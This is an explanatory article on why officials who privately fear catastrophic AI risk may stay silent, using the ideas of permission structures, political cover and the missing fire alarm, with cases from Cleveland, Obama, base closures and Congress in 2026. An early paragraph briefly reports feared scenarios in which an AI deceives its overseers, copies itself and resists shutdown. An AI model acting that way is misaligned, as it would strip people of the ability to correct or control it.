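# Permission structures and political cover for officials acting on AI risk

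## The choice an official faces when AI is called a catastrophic danger

Permission structures and political cover are two ideas for explaining why politicians who take a danger seriously may keep quiet about it until something makes it safer to speak. A permission structure is a set of signals that lets people take a position their own side would otherwise treat as a betrayal or an embarrassment. Political cover is anything an official can later cite to shift or reduce blame for a decision. Both ideas are relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because scientists and company heads have warned the American and British governments since 2023 that it might one day kill very large numbers of people.

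An official can believe such a warning and still do nothing in public, because experts dispute the danger from AI and a person who raises it can look foolish long before anyone knows who was right. Axios pointed out in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. By contrast with AI, a legislator who learned of such a plane would normally alert the press. Silence is poor evidence of what an official thinks, because a quiet member of Congress may be worried, may consider the warnings nonsense, or may never have read them.

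### What the warnings claim and who disputes them

People who call AI a catastrophic danger claim that AI much more capable than today's could kill most or all people, or permanently take control of the future from humans. They mainly fear that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are heading toward superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

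Axios describes several ways AI could cause disaster. People could use powerful AI to design biological weapons, launch devastating cyberattacks or cripple infrastructure. A system acting on its own could deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. Or AI could improve AI faster than humans can follow, until its makers can no longer control the result. Misuse is probably the easiest of these for a politician to talk about, because governments already police weapons and hacking, while a system that resists shutdown can still sound like science fiction.

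Many of the people making the claim build the technology. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent and says the company still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has estimated 10 to 20 percent, and Elon Musk has gone as high as 20. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects humans to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies build it without better methods of alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. These figures are personal judgments, and Axios notes that inside a laboratory "10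 percent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The speakers know the systems through their jobs, but those jobs can also make their warnings look self-interested. Some readers took Hubinger's post for fear marketing because it came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

Some people with standing doubt that AI is a catastrophic danger. According to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026), Pentagon officials dismissed Anthropic researchers' September 2026 warnings as a cyclical panic about data centers. An essayist for the technology publisher O'Reilly calls the term "superintelligence" ill-defined and next to useless, siding with "AI as Normal Technology", a widely read article written against talk of superintelligence. The essayist mainly objects that an AI with no will of its own cannot recognize a problem and want to solve it. One senior House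 Democrat told Andrew Solender, whose report *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) surveyed members of Congress that September, that people who bring "extreme predictions" usually damage their own credibility.

### Public positions in order of exposure

A public position is a recorded commitment, such as a statement, a signature, sponsorship of a bill or a vote. Some positions expose an official far more than others. The table lists them in their usual order, from least to most exposed, starting with asking a question at a hearing, which barely counts as a position.

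| Act | What it commits the official to | Who can punish it most easily |
|---|---|---|
| Question at a hearing | Nothing; the witness has to answer | The press, if the question sounds silly |
| Statement or post | A view, in words the official chose | The press, and primary voters if it breaks with the party |
| Signature on a letter or pledge | Someone else's words, beside other people's names | Primary voters, and donors with a stake in the subject |
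| Sponsorship of a bill | A particular remedy, with costs for particular companies | Donors, and party leaders who did not want the bill |
| Recorded vote | A yes or no on a fixed text | Party leaders at once; primary voters and donors at the next election |
| Signature or veto by a president or governor | The outcome itself | All of them, since nobody else shares the decision |

The order is only approximate, since a vote cast with 400 colleagues may expose a member less than a statement made alone. An official's place in it also doesn't show how worried they are, as the responses to the September 2026 warnings show. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, posted that Congress should hold a special session on AI, which sounds drastic but commits her to no remedy. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was milder, posting that "we need AI to flourish" and asking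 for prudence, but he had already introduced a bill with the California Democrat Ted Lieu that would make developers build a human-operated "kill switch" into their systems.

Some measures draw support from officials who disagree about the danger. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, and Lieu had privately pitched the same idea to House Democratic leaders. The senior Democrat who thought the extinction warnings were wrong also liked the committee, because it would save other members' staff from learning the subject. That member would speak only anonymously, so skeptics too may prefer to keep their views off the record.

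Party leaders can punish members, but they can also spare them the choice by keeping a bill off the floor, so that nobody has to vote on it. House Speaker Mike Johnson scheduled a bill confined to data centers for the last days before the election recess and gave no sign of planning a broader push on AI, Solender reported. When leaders don't force a vote, many lawmakers take less committal positions. Growing numbers of them called for new rules that week, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026), and most could do so without going further.

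Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has gone further, announcing a bill with Representative Greg Casar of Texas to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. On December 1, 2026, he told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. He expected some people to call him "an alarmist", as Giella reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026), and said Congress had to resist pressure from technology companies' campaign contributions and lobbying. This is one side's account of its opponents, and Sanders, who has long campaigned against corporate donors, has less to fear from them than most senators. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he plans to try again in January 2027, when the party he sits with will have a Senate majority, though that does not guarantee a majority for his bill.

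British officials have similar options, but the people who can punish them for their choice are different. Members of Parliament rarely face primaries, so the party leadership and its whips matter more, and a minister who publicly contradicts government policy is expected to resign. Because royal assent is a formality, the closest British equivalent to a governor's veto is a minister's decision not to introduce a bill.

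### The missing fire alarm

The AI field has its own account of why people fail to act on a danger they can see. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, gave it in an essay announced in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017). He was arguing against people who wanted to postpone safety research and said little about politicians, but his argument also applies to them.

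In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm matters mainly because it makes reacting socially safe, and less because it informs people. Smoke coming from under a door is stronger evidence of fire than an alarm, yet people who hesitate over smoke will leave when the alarm rings. If they hesitated for lack of evidence, they would respond more readily to the smoke. The alarm creates common knowledge, since everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving.

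Yudkowsky's evidence is a psychology experiment reported in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latané and Darley, 1968). The researchers let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Some students sat alone, some sat in groups of three in which nobody knew the smoke was staged, and some sat with two actors told to ignore it. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with 10 percent of those sitting with the actors. Someone reported it in only three of the eight groups of three ordinary students (38 percent), and some of the rest stayed in the room while the smoke made them cough.

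If each of three students had behaved like a student alone, the chance that at least one would report the smoke would have been 1 − 0.25³, or about 98 percent. Being in a group cut it to 38 percent. Yudkowsky attributes this to pluralistic ignorance, in which each person hides their own worry to avoid looking panicky, sees the others doing the same, and assumes they are calm.

Yudkowsky predicts arguable signs but no clear alarm before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, most observers concluded that chess was easier than they had thought, not that AI had advanced. Even inventors can misjudge how close they are. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told Orville that powered flight was fifty years away. Yudkowsky also suggests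 that people who feel too uncertain to act imagine that everyone shared their estimate of the odds and agreed on the right response. If acting would then feel quite different, uncertainty about the odds was not what held them back.

The weak point is the claim about alarms. Grace (2021), writing for the research group AI Impacts, replied that people often ignore real fire alarms, and an experiment at Brown University supports her. Kinateder and Warren (2016), in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, sounded a fire alarm while 150 participants worked on a dummy task, half of them in a real laboratory and half in a virtual copy of it. Of the 50 who were alone, 26 left. The other 100 were each with a bystander, whose behavior had a large effect. When the bystander ignored the alarm, 9 of 50 participants left, and when the bystander walked out, 38 of 50 did.

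Participants in the same experiment rated afterwards how much danger they had felt, and the ratings did not differ reliably between the three conditions, although behavior differed enormously. People sitting next to a calm stranger seem to have stayed without feeling clearly safer. The evidence is thin, because the ratings came after the event and the difference between conditions fell only just short of statistical significance. By Grace's account, Latané and Darley leaned towards the other reading, that calm company persuades people nothing is wrong. *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited*, a review of research on fires, allows for both. The distinction matters for officials because one who has privately stayed worried needs only a safe moment to speak, while one reassured by calm colleagues would first have to change their mind.

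Grace guesses that fire alarms mostly help by alerting people who have not noticed the fire, for instance because they are asleep. When embarrassment holds people back, she thinks an alarm works less through common knowledge than by giving them something outside their own judgment to point to. She compares this to hiring McKinsey so that, if a decision turns out badly, it was not only yours. This kind of help comes in degrees and does not require everybody to hear an alarm at once. People notice a smell, somebody asks about it, somebody braver gets up to look, and concern gradually builds. Congress in September 2026 looked more like this than like a sudden response to an alarm, since dozens of members spoke up but their leaders did not change their positions.

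### How officials differ from the people in the room

Unlike a student who walks out of a smoky room, a legislator who speaks out about AI is in as much danger as before, and so is everyone else until a majority passes legislation. The first official to speak out takes on all the reputational harm of looking alarmist and, at best, makes others somewhat more likely to follow.

The students also had to worry about the opinions of only two strangers, for a few minutes. An official has rivals who benefit from the official's mistakes and can search the official's record for them. Suppose a senator warns of catastrophe in 2026 and none has come by 2030. The warning may have been wrong, or it may have prompted precautions that worked. That is harder to check than whether there was a fire after an alarm goes off, and opponents will call the warning a mistake in their advertisements either way.

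Unlike the students, who had to guess what the others thought, officials have polls. About two in three Americans see at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to a Politico poll that Giella cites, so a politician who keeps quiet for fear of ridicule may be misjudging voters. Still, people can tell a pollster they are worried without having to act on it. In November 2026, voters acted on a more local concern, passing 46 of 47 measures restricting data centers. An official can respond to anger over data centers with a bill about electricity and land, as Johnson did, without mentioning extinction.

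Unlike the students, officials can find out what their colleagues think. They can question witnesses, ask for briefings and talk behind closed doors. Frank private conversations could solve the problem of hidden worry, but a senator who learns that thirty others are frightened still has to decide whose name goes on the bill.

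## What permission structures and political cover are, and how they differ

A senator deciding whether to put their name on an AI bill may fear both the party activist who will call it a surrender as soon as it appears and the opponent in a later campaign who will ask why the senator backed a law that drove an employer out of the state. A permission structure helps with the activist, and political cover helps with the opponent. The term "permission structure" came from campaign consulting, while most of what is known about political cover comes from political scientists who study Congress.

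### A newspaper's endorsement in Cleveland

In 1989 David Axelrod, the Democratic consultant who later became Barack Obama's chief strategist, worked for Michael White, a Black state senator running for mayor of Cleveland. Ken Snyder, a protégé of Axelrod's, told The New Republic for a 2008 profile that Axelrod felt "there almost had to be a permission structure" before certain white voters would consider a Black candidate. According to Talking Points Memo's *Obama's 'Permission Structure' And His Last, Best Chance*, which quotes the profile, the city's daily newspaper, The Plain Dealer, provided that permission structure by endorsing White. White won 81 percent of the vote in the city's white wards against George Forbes, the president of the city council.

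The idea is that some white voters already liked White but felt uneasy about going against what people around them expected. An endorsement from a respected local institution made voting for him seem less like a break with those expectations, even if they learned nothing new about him from it.

The 81 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Forbes was also Black, so the white voters who turned out in November had no white candidate to choose. Many of them detested Forbes, who had called one white opponent "a racist and a pimp". White had also won white support by opposing school busing, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *2 Blacks Fighting to Become Cleveland Mayor* (1989). In an October poll, he led Forbes 66 percent to 9 among white voters. Given his opponent and his position on busing, he might have carried the white wards without any newspaper's help.

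The primary is a better test. It had five well-known candidates, and most observers expected Black voters to back Forbes and white voters to back Benny Bonanno, a court clerk. According to the Los Angeles Times, few people took White seriously until The Plain Dealer endorsed him in the last weeks. He then reached the final two as the only candidate with substantial support from both groups. He drew 48 percent of his votes from the largely white west side, while Forbes drew 7 percent of his from there. So after the endorsement, many white voters who could have chosen a white candidate chose White. But some may have liked him all along and voted for him once the endorsement made them think he could win, which would explain their choice without any racial embarrassment.

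Cleveland's voters also cast secret ballots, whereas a member of Congress's supporters can look up how the member voted. No neighbor could have punished a Cleveland voter for the vote itself, so any permission voters got must have affected what they were willing to say aloud during the campaign or how they felt about themselves.

### Obama applies the phrase to Congress

Obama made the phrase "permission structure" famous at a press conference on April 30, 2013, two weeks after a bill to extend background checks on gun buyers failed in the Senate. Jonathan Karl of ABC asked whether he could still get his agenda through Congress. Obama answered that he could not force Republicans to agree with him, though he thought some of them knew "deep down" what was right. "Their base thinks that compromise with me is somehow a betrayal," he said, and they worried about primaries. He said he would try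 to create a permission structure for them, but that it would take time.

Columnists laughed at him. Maureen Dowd of The New York Times repeated the phrase with a question mark and recommended a line about weakness from the TV drama *The Borgias*. Dana Milbank of The Washington Post wrote that a president should lead, and "bang heads if necessary". The political scientist Andrew Rudalevige doubted that the phrase would catch on with sports commentators in *"Juice" Meets the "Permission Structure"*, published by The Monkey Cage. The next day reporters asked the White House press secretary, Jay Carney, whose permission the lawmakers were waiting for. According to National Review, Carney seemed surprised and called the term "a phrase that's in common usage here". He explained it as a way for the president to find common ground with Republicans on the budget.

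Carney talked about common ground, which depends on what two sides want, whereas Obama had been talking about what a Republican's own voters would tolerate. White House and Senate aides told Talking Points Memo that Obama wanted a bipartisan group of senators to write a budget deal without his visible involvement. He had been inviting members of both parties to dinner to find out who might be willing, and he then meant to step back. Senator Pat Toomey of Pennsylvania, a Republican who co-wrote the failed gun bill, had just explained why stepping back could help. He said some of his colleagues "did not want to be seen helping the president". Obama was trying to remove his own name because Republican voters distrusted it, whereas Axelrod had added a name that voters trusted in Cleveland.

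The same aides also used the phrase for a different mechanism. House Republicans were harder to win over than senators, and one Democratic aide suggested that for them a permission structure meant arranging the procedure so that they could hide that they had given in. A member whose supporters see the compromise and accept it has permission, but one who hides it will be in trouble when they find out. Obama never got his grand bargain on the budget, so the episode doesn't show that either method works.

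Rudalevige agreed that members of Congress cannot ignore their constituents, but he objected that Obama had assumed too quickly that members freed from those constituents would vote with him. Some Republicans opposed higher taxes because they thought they were bad. To get the votes he needed, Rudalevige wrote, Obama would in practice have to beat many of these Republicans in 2014 and replace them with Democrats. The same objection applies whenever someone attributes an official's silence to a lack of permission. That explanation assumes the official already agrees with a position, and the people who offer it tend to want the official to agree with them.

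The side whose reaction an official fears can be a party, a profession, a religious community or a group of donors. The signals that make up a permission structure can come from a newspaper, a colleague who goes first or, as Obama hoped, an unpopular president who stays out of sight.

### Blame, and how it reaches an official

Political cover has a longer academic history. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about earning credit for popular ones. He traced this to a negativity bias among voters, who are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Suppose a law gives a hundred dollars each to a thousand people and takes the same sum from each of a thousand others. If both groups reacted equally strongly, a politician would gain as many supporters as opponents. If Weaver is right, the losers react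 more strongly, so the law hurts the politician even though the total gains and losses are equal.

Blame avoidance means choosing what to do based more on the blame it could bring than on the credit. The strategies Weaver lists include keeping a subject off the agenda, passing the decision to someone else, finding a scapegoat, and abandoning an unpopular position to join the popular side. He also predicts that politicians will sometimes give up the power to decide, even when keeping it would let them claim credit.

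Political cover, such as an expert report, a legal opinion or the votes of the other party, makes several of these moves possible. Officials usually collect it before they act, and they may never need to use it. It can protect a decision to wait as well as a decision to act.

Political cover is most useful when voters would otherwise blame an official for a policy's effects. R. Douglas Arnold's book *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) gives two conditions for such blame, which Hamel (2025) summarizes in *Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects*. First, the effect must be visible, meaning that people notice it in daily life, as they notice losing a job or paying a new tax. Most people would not notice a change of a few cents in the price of bread. Second, the effect must be traceable, meaning that voters can see that government caused it and can link it to a particular politician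 or party. Traceability falls as the chain of causes between an official's act and the outcome gets longer. If an AI law led a company to cancel a data center in a member's own district, the effect would be highly visible and traceable. If the same law made every chatbot in the country slightly less useful, hardly anyone would notice or know whom to blame.

Legislators also must consider voters who have no opinion yet. Wikisum's *Arnold*, a set of student notes on the book, says Arnold's legislators estimate how likely "potential preferences" are to become real ones, and that this often depends on an instigator, an articulate person who tells the public what happened. An official may therefore worry about an AI vote that no constituent has ever mentioned, because a rival with an advertising budget can later act as the instigator.

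It is uncertain how far voters behave as Arnold thought. Hamel compared two job programs from the 1930s, both championed by Democrats and opposed by most Republican leaders. The Works Progress Administration hired people directly and paid them with government checks. The Public Works Administration paid private contractors, who did their own hiring, so workers had less reason to connect the job with the government. Moving from a county at the 10th percentile of Works Progress spending to one at the 90th raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote by about 1.46 percentage points. Spending through contractors had no discernible effect. This supports Arnold, but the effect is small for such a large difference in spending, and it concerns credit, not blame. Hamel also cites contrary evidence from a 2023 study by Rendleman and Yoder, which found that governors who enacted a state tax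 credit for low earners gained votes and approval, although most recipients of such credits hardly recognize them as government help.

*The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives* reports two survey experiments in which political elites responded to traceability and prospective voters were indifferent to it. The voters were judging policies in advance, and they might still assign blame after something went wrong. But if the result holds up, officials may be seeking more protection from voters than they need. Cover can change what an official does even if it would fail as a defense, as long as the official believes it would work.

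### The base-closing commissions

The best-known American example of cover is the system Congress set up in 1988 for closing military bases. Active-duty forces had shrunk from about 3.5 million in the late 1960s to about 2 million, and the country plainly had too many bases. Yet as Conversable Economist's *Update on the Military Base Realignment and Closure Process* (2025) explains, members of Congress would not vote to close a base in their own district or state, or in anyone else's, for fear that theirs would come next. No major base closed between 1977 and 1987. Congress also forbade studies of whether particular bases should close, demanded an environmental impact statement for every proposal and attached riders to spending bills to block individual closures, according to Mayer's *The Limits of Delegation*.

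Under the new system, an independent commission drew up a single list, and Congress promised in advance not to amend it. The list took effect unless Congress passed a resolution to stop it, which the president could veto. This protected members better than the vote for or against the whole list that Conversable Economist describes. In 1989 the House rejected such a resolution by 381 to 43. Of the 43 members who voted to stop the closures, 31 came from Illinois, California and New Jersey, which together accounted for 70 percent of the projected savings. They could tell voters they had fought for the local base, even though it still closed.

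*The Political Economy of Military Base Redevelopment* (Reilly and Coyne, 2025) counts 121 major bases closed in five rounds between 1988 and 2005. The rounds are an example of Weaver's surrender of discretion. They also fit Arnold's account, because a worker who lost a job at a closed base could blame the commission, the Pentagon or the president, but would have had trouble tracing the loss to one representative.

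The military base closures were a nearly pure case of political cover. Members of Congress already agreed that the country had too many bases, but they wanted somebody else to be responsible for the details. Permission mattered little because members of both parties protected their local bases, so a Republican who accepted the closure list was not betraying Republicans.

For the same reason, the base-closing commission is a poor model for most other problems. *Let's All Stop Talking About the Base-Closing Commissions* (Mother Jones, 2012) approvingly quotes the blogger Atrios, who wrote that everybody wanted to close some bases but no politician wanted to answer for closing the ones at home, and that no other issue was like that. *Running for Cover* (Brito, 2010) attributes the commissions' success to their unusual structure and warns that independence alone would not have been enough. Most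 commissions produce a report that Congress is free to ignore. A commission on AI would face an additional difficulty, because the officials it was meant to protect do not agree that there is a catastrophic danger.

The political cover also had limits for base closures themselves. After the bases closed, local interests fought over the land, and in 2017 more than 70,000 acres, about 19 percent of the total, still had no new owner. After the 2005 round, which cost far more than planned, Congress turned down repeated Pentagon requests for another. Voters can also trace a vote to create a commission back to the legislators who cast it.

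Atrios also complained that politicians already have enough ways to escape accountability. Voters who cannot tell who closed a base cannot punish or reward anyone for it. Supporters of the commissions can reply that the alternative was ten years in which no bases closed. Mayer thinks the legislature has the last word and should have it, which suggests that this kind of cover lasts only as long as legislators want it.

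### Standing beforehand, blame afterwards

Permission concerns an official's standing with their own side when they act, while cover concerns who gets blamed later. That blame may come from voters at large, a rival, a court or an inquiry. An official can have either permission or cover without the other.

A politician can gain permission and lose cover at the same time, as British parliamentary votes show. On most questions, party managers called whips tell members how to vote. Members who obey have some cover, because constituents know that the party decided. On a free vote, the whips give no instructions, so members have permission to vote either way, but they can't say they were following the party if the law turns out badly.

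The reverse also happens. A Republican senator who backs limits on AI companies might cite a long report by respected engineers. The report would help the senator at an inquiry years later, but it would do little in a primary next spring if Republican voters thought the engineers were Democrats.

Often, though, one signal provides both permission and cover. When members of both parties sponsor a bill, a Republican can show Republican voters that other Republicans support it, which is permission. The same list of sponsors provides cover by making it difficult for either party to attack the other over the results. Hamel similarly notes that voters cannot reward a party for a benefit that the leaders of both parties supported. It is therefore more useful to ask which of the two a particular official lacked than whether a bipartisan bill is permission or cover.

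### Persuasion, pressure and what is sayable

An official may also speak up for reasons that involve neither permission structures nor political cover. One is persuasion, which changes what the official thinks about the danger or the remedy. For example, a senator may read the evidence, conclude that the risk is real and say so without waiting for anyone else.

Pressure makes an official expect to suffer more for keeping quiet than for taking a position. A party leader can threaten to take away a committee seat, or constituents can fill a town hall and demand an answer. The official may still think the position is wrong and may still expect to suffer for taking it. Milbank was recommending pressure when he advised banging heads, which may explain why permission sounded feeble to him. Obama was describing people who already faced plenty of pressure, all of it from the other direction.

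The range of positions that a politician can hold without seeming extreme can also shift. Political writers call this range the Overton window, after the policy analyst Joseph Overton. A shift in the window helps all officials, including those with no endorser to cite, while permission helps only some. An evangelical leader's support for an AI bill might free a conservative from Alabama to speak but do nothing for a liberal from Vermont, who did not need it. Permission is also easier to lose, because the leader can withdraw the endorsement, whereas no one person can reverse a change in what sounds normal. Many permissions may add up to such a change over time, as each official who speaks makes the next one look less odd, until nobody needs an excuse to speak.

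### Endorsements that inform and reports written to be cited

The definitions are harder to apply when an endorsement also contains new information. Suppose a retired general whom Republicans admire supports an AI safety bill and reveals that a model helped testers plan an attack on the power grid. A Republican who signs on the next day may have been alarmed by the revelation, or may have been alarmed for a year and waiting for somebody like the general to support the bill. Telling these apart requires considering the revelation and the endorsement separately. The evidence explains the decision if the member would have signed on after hearing it from an unknown academic. If the general's support would have been enough without the revelation, the member was probably responding to who the general is.

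A bare endorsement can also be evidence. When support comes from someone whose interests or loyalties would lead one to expect opposition, a listener may reasonably conclude that the case is strong and change their mind without seeing any documents. "Permission" should cover only the effect an endorsement would still have if the official had learned nothing from it. By that standard even Cleveland is a mixed case, since readers of The Plain Dealer may have learned something about White.

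The events of September 2026 are mixed in the same way. After researchers at Anthropic warned of extinction, dozens of members of Congress called for action. Some members may not have known that people inside a leading company thought this, while others may have known and been glad to have someone to quote.

When a minister orders an expert report in order to cite it, the decision seems to have been made already, and the report is cover for the minister. The test is whether the minister would have buried an unwelcome answer. If so, the report was never going to inform the decision. But the same report can affect other readers differently. It may convince a backbencher with an open mind, and a colleague who distrusts the minister but trusts the report's chair may take it as permission.

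The base-closing commissions were more honest than that, because Congress did not know which bases would be on the list and had to accept the result. Alan Greenspan's commission on Social Security in the early 1980s falls in between. Its proposals formed the basis of a 1983 law that extended the pension system's solvency into the early 2030s, so members of Congress got a plan that both worked and could be attributed to someone else.

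### A worked example

Some invented numbers make the differences easier to see. Suppose speaking publicly about catastrophic AI risk is worth 4 to an official, counting the good it might do and any credit it might bring, and silence is worth 0. A successful attack on the official as an alarmist or a traitor to the party would mean a loss of 20, and the official puts the chance of one at 0.4. The expected loss is 0.4 × 20 = 8, so the net value of speaking is 4 − 8 = −4 and the official keeps quiet. The loss from an attack is five times the gain from speaking, the kind of imbalance Weaver had in mind.

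If someone trusted by the official's own party now endorses the same view, the chance of a successful attack drops to 0.1. The expected loss falls to 2, so speaking is worth 4 − 2 = 2, and the official speaks. The official's beliefs about AI have not changed, since speaking is still worth 4 before accounting for a possible attack.

Suppose instead that no endorsement comes, but a briefing convinces the official that the danger is greater than they had thought, and the value of speaking rises to 9. The chance of an attack is still 0.4. Speaking is now worth 9 − 8 = 1, and again the official speaks. Cover and pressure can produce the same result by other routes:

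| What changed | Value of speaking | Chance of a successful attack | Cost of the attack | Net value of speaking | Value of silence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0.4 | 20 | −4 | 0 | Silent |
| Permission | 4 | 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 0 | Speaks |
| Cover | 4 | 0.4 | 8 | 0.8 | 0 | Speaks |
| Persuasion | 9 | 0.4 | 20 | 1 | 0 | Speaks |
| Pressure | 4 | 0.4 | 20 | −4 | −5 | Speaks |

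In the table, an official who would lose nothing by staying silent speaks if *V* > *p* × *C*, where *V* is the value of speaking, *p* is the chance of a successful attack and *C* is the harm it would do to the official. From the starting point, the official would speak if permission alone lowered *p* below 0.2, cover alone lowered *C* below 10, or persuasion alone raised *V* above 8. Matching permission to *p* and cover to *C* is a simplification, because a good enough excuse may also lower *p* by discouraging rivals from attacking at all.

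Small changes can work together where each would fail alone. If an endorsement cuts the chance of an attack only to 0.3, speaking is still worth −2. If a report cuts the harm from an attack only to 12, speaking is worth −0.8. With both, speaking is worth 4 − 3.6 = 0.4. Someone who studied only the endorsement might see officials repeatedly ignore it and wrongly conclude that endorsements don't matter.

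Rudalevige's objection corresponds to a low *V* here. An official who thinks the warnings are mostly nonsense might value speaking at 1. Even with the endorsement, that comes to 1 − 2 = −1, so the official stays silent, because permission can make it easier to voice a belief but can't create one.

The chance of attack is also the official's own estimate, which may be wrong. If the true chance was 0.1 all along, an accurate poll could have the same effect as the endorsement. This would be a kind of persuasion, but about voters, and it would not change the official's view of AI.

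### Observations that would separate permission from persuasion

An official with permission and an official who has changed their mind may issue the same press release. To tell them apart, one has to look at what happens before and after the release and at what the official says anonymously.

| Observation | If the cause was permission | If the cause was persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Private remarks before the endorsement | Already worried | Doubtful or undecided |
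| Anonymous surveys before and after | Little change | More worried afterwards |
| Who changes position | Mainly officials whose supporters trust the endorser | Officials who saw the evidence, in either party |
| Officials who are about to retire | Many spoke up earlier | No earlier than the rest |
| The same evidence without the famous name | Few move | About as many move |
| The endorser backs out | Many go quiet | Most carry on |

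Private remarks are the most direct evidence, but they are also the easiest to fake. An official who has just changed position has a strong incentive to claim they have been worried for years, so a memo or message written at the time is much stronger evidence than a recollection.

Retirement can help show whether politics is keeping officials quiet, because it changes their political incentives but not the evidence about AI. If leaving office cuts the harm from an attack from 20 to 5, speaking has a net value of 4 − 2 = 2, and the official needs no endorsement. So if worried legislators are being held back by their own side, some should speak out soon after announcing that they will not run again. If retiring members are as quiet as everybody else, the others may not be hiding much concern. But some retiring members may stay quiet because they want jobs in the industry.

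The test of withdrawn support also follows from the numbers. If the endorser backs out and the chance of an attack returns to 0.4, the official who had only permission is back at −4 and goes quiet, while the persuaded official is still at 1. The test works only if conditions return to what they were. If a well-funded campaign raises the chance of attack to 0.5, the persuaded official drops to 9 − 10 = −1 and goes quiet too, despite still holding the new belief, so an official who falls silent after a wave of hostile advertising may have been sincere.

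Officials' speeches are poor evidence of whether they needed permission or were convinced by the science. An official who needed permission has good reason to talk about the science, and one who was convinced by it may still quote the endorser because the endorser is popular with constituents.

An experiment could distinguish permission from persuasion better than any of these observations. Researchers could give some legislators or their senior staff an endorsement without evidence, others the evidence without an endorsement, others both, and the rest neither. Half of each group would answer anonymously and half on the record. The endorsement would be working as permission if it changed only the answers on the record, and persuading people if it changed the anonymous answers too. The survey experiments on traceability show that political elites will answer questions of this kind, although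 getting them to answer on the record about extinction would be harder.

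## Whether officials hold worries they do not voice

The permission explanation assumes that many officials privately fear what advanced AI could do. Officials' silence has at least three rival explanations. They may never have heard the case for concern, they may have heard it and rejected it, or they may lack the time and staff to act on it.

In principle, the different reasons for officials' silence on AI risk can be told apart by how officials behave. Those who don't know the case should respond to a good briefing. Those who disagree will not be persuaded by a briefing or by who else has signed a statement. Those who are overstretched should act once they are given a finished bill or a short statement. Only those who lack permission should sound alarmed in private but stay quiet in public.

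### Alarm at dinner and at a roundtable

The most direct testimony of private alarm comes from Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (mid-2025), he described a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The guests had come to warn the official but held back, and the boldest thing they said was that future AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that they had much bigger worries, fearing that AI would improve itself into a superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map", and thought this could start in as little as three years. Soares wrote that he occasionally has dinner with officials who think this way.

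Soares and Yudkowsky sought endorsements for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shortly before it was published. Several national security professionals endorsed it, but most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none of them would endorse it publicly, as the permission explanation predicts.

The evidence is highly selected, as Soares partly acknowledges. He does not say how many dinners or members of Congress he means, and he is not free to share the details. Officials who accept a dinner with people worried about AI are not a random sample. He was also asking readers to order the book and arguing that blunt warnings work, so he had reasons to remember the encouraging conversations. People have told him that the officials were probably just saying what their supporters wanted to hear. If so, their public silence reflected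 their views better than their private remarks did. A member of Congress also risks little by praising a book in private, and could take the danger seriously without wanting their name on a book with that title. The dinners are good evidence that some officials hold the fear, but almost no evidence of how many do.

Some members of Congress have voiced such fears in front of reporters. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Dave Min, a California Democrat, describes a roundtable that a House Oversight subcommittee held with AI executives and academics on April 16, 2026. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether any panelist believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits, and imagined the house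 on fire in ten years.

Other members had different concerns, including fake pornography, the energy AI uses and federal workers giving chatbots sensitive data. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared one company's automated factories to Star Trek and asked how districts could attract AI firms. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told the members he did not think AI would kill them, but he wanted the government to seriously fund safety research.

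The roundtable was quiet mainly because Congress was busy with the war with Iran and a fight over surveillance powers. Members spoke under their own names, which counts against the idea that Congress keeps its fear of catastrophe secret. But Crane phrased his fear as a question, which committed him to nothing. Members of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party had been similarly open at an earlier hearing, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, said there that he wanted no AI released, American or Chinese, "until we know it's safe".

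Min's later reply to a reporter is better evidence of reluctance. At the roundtable, he had said he feared "a revolution" if Congress did not prepare for AI's effects on people in members' districts. For NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, published in June 2026, Anusha Mathur used public records to classify 256 members as "critical", "mixed" or "positive", and she classified Min as "critical". She then emailed members to ask whether they agreed. Min replied with a statement that began with AI's exciting innovation, and she moved him to "mixed".

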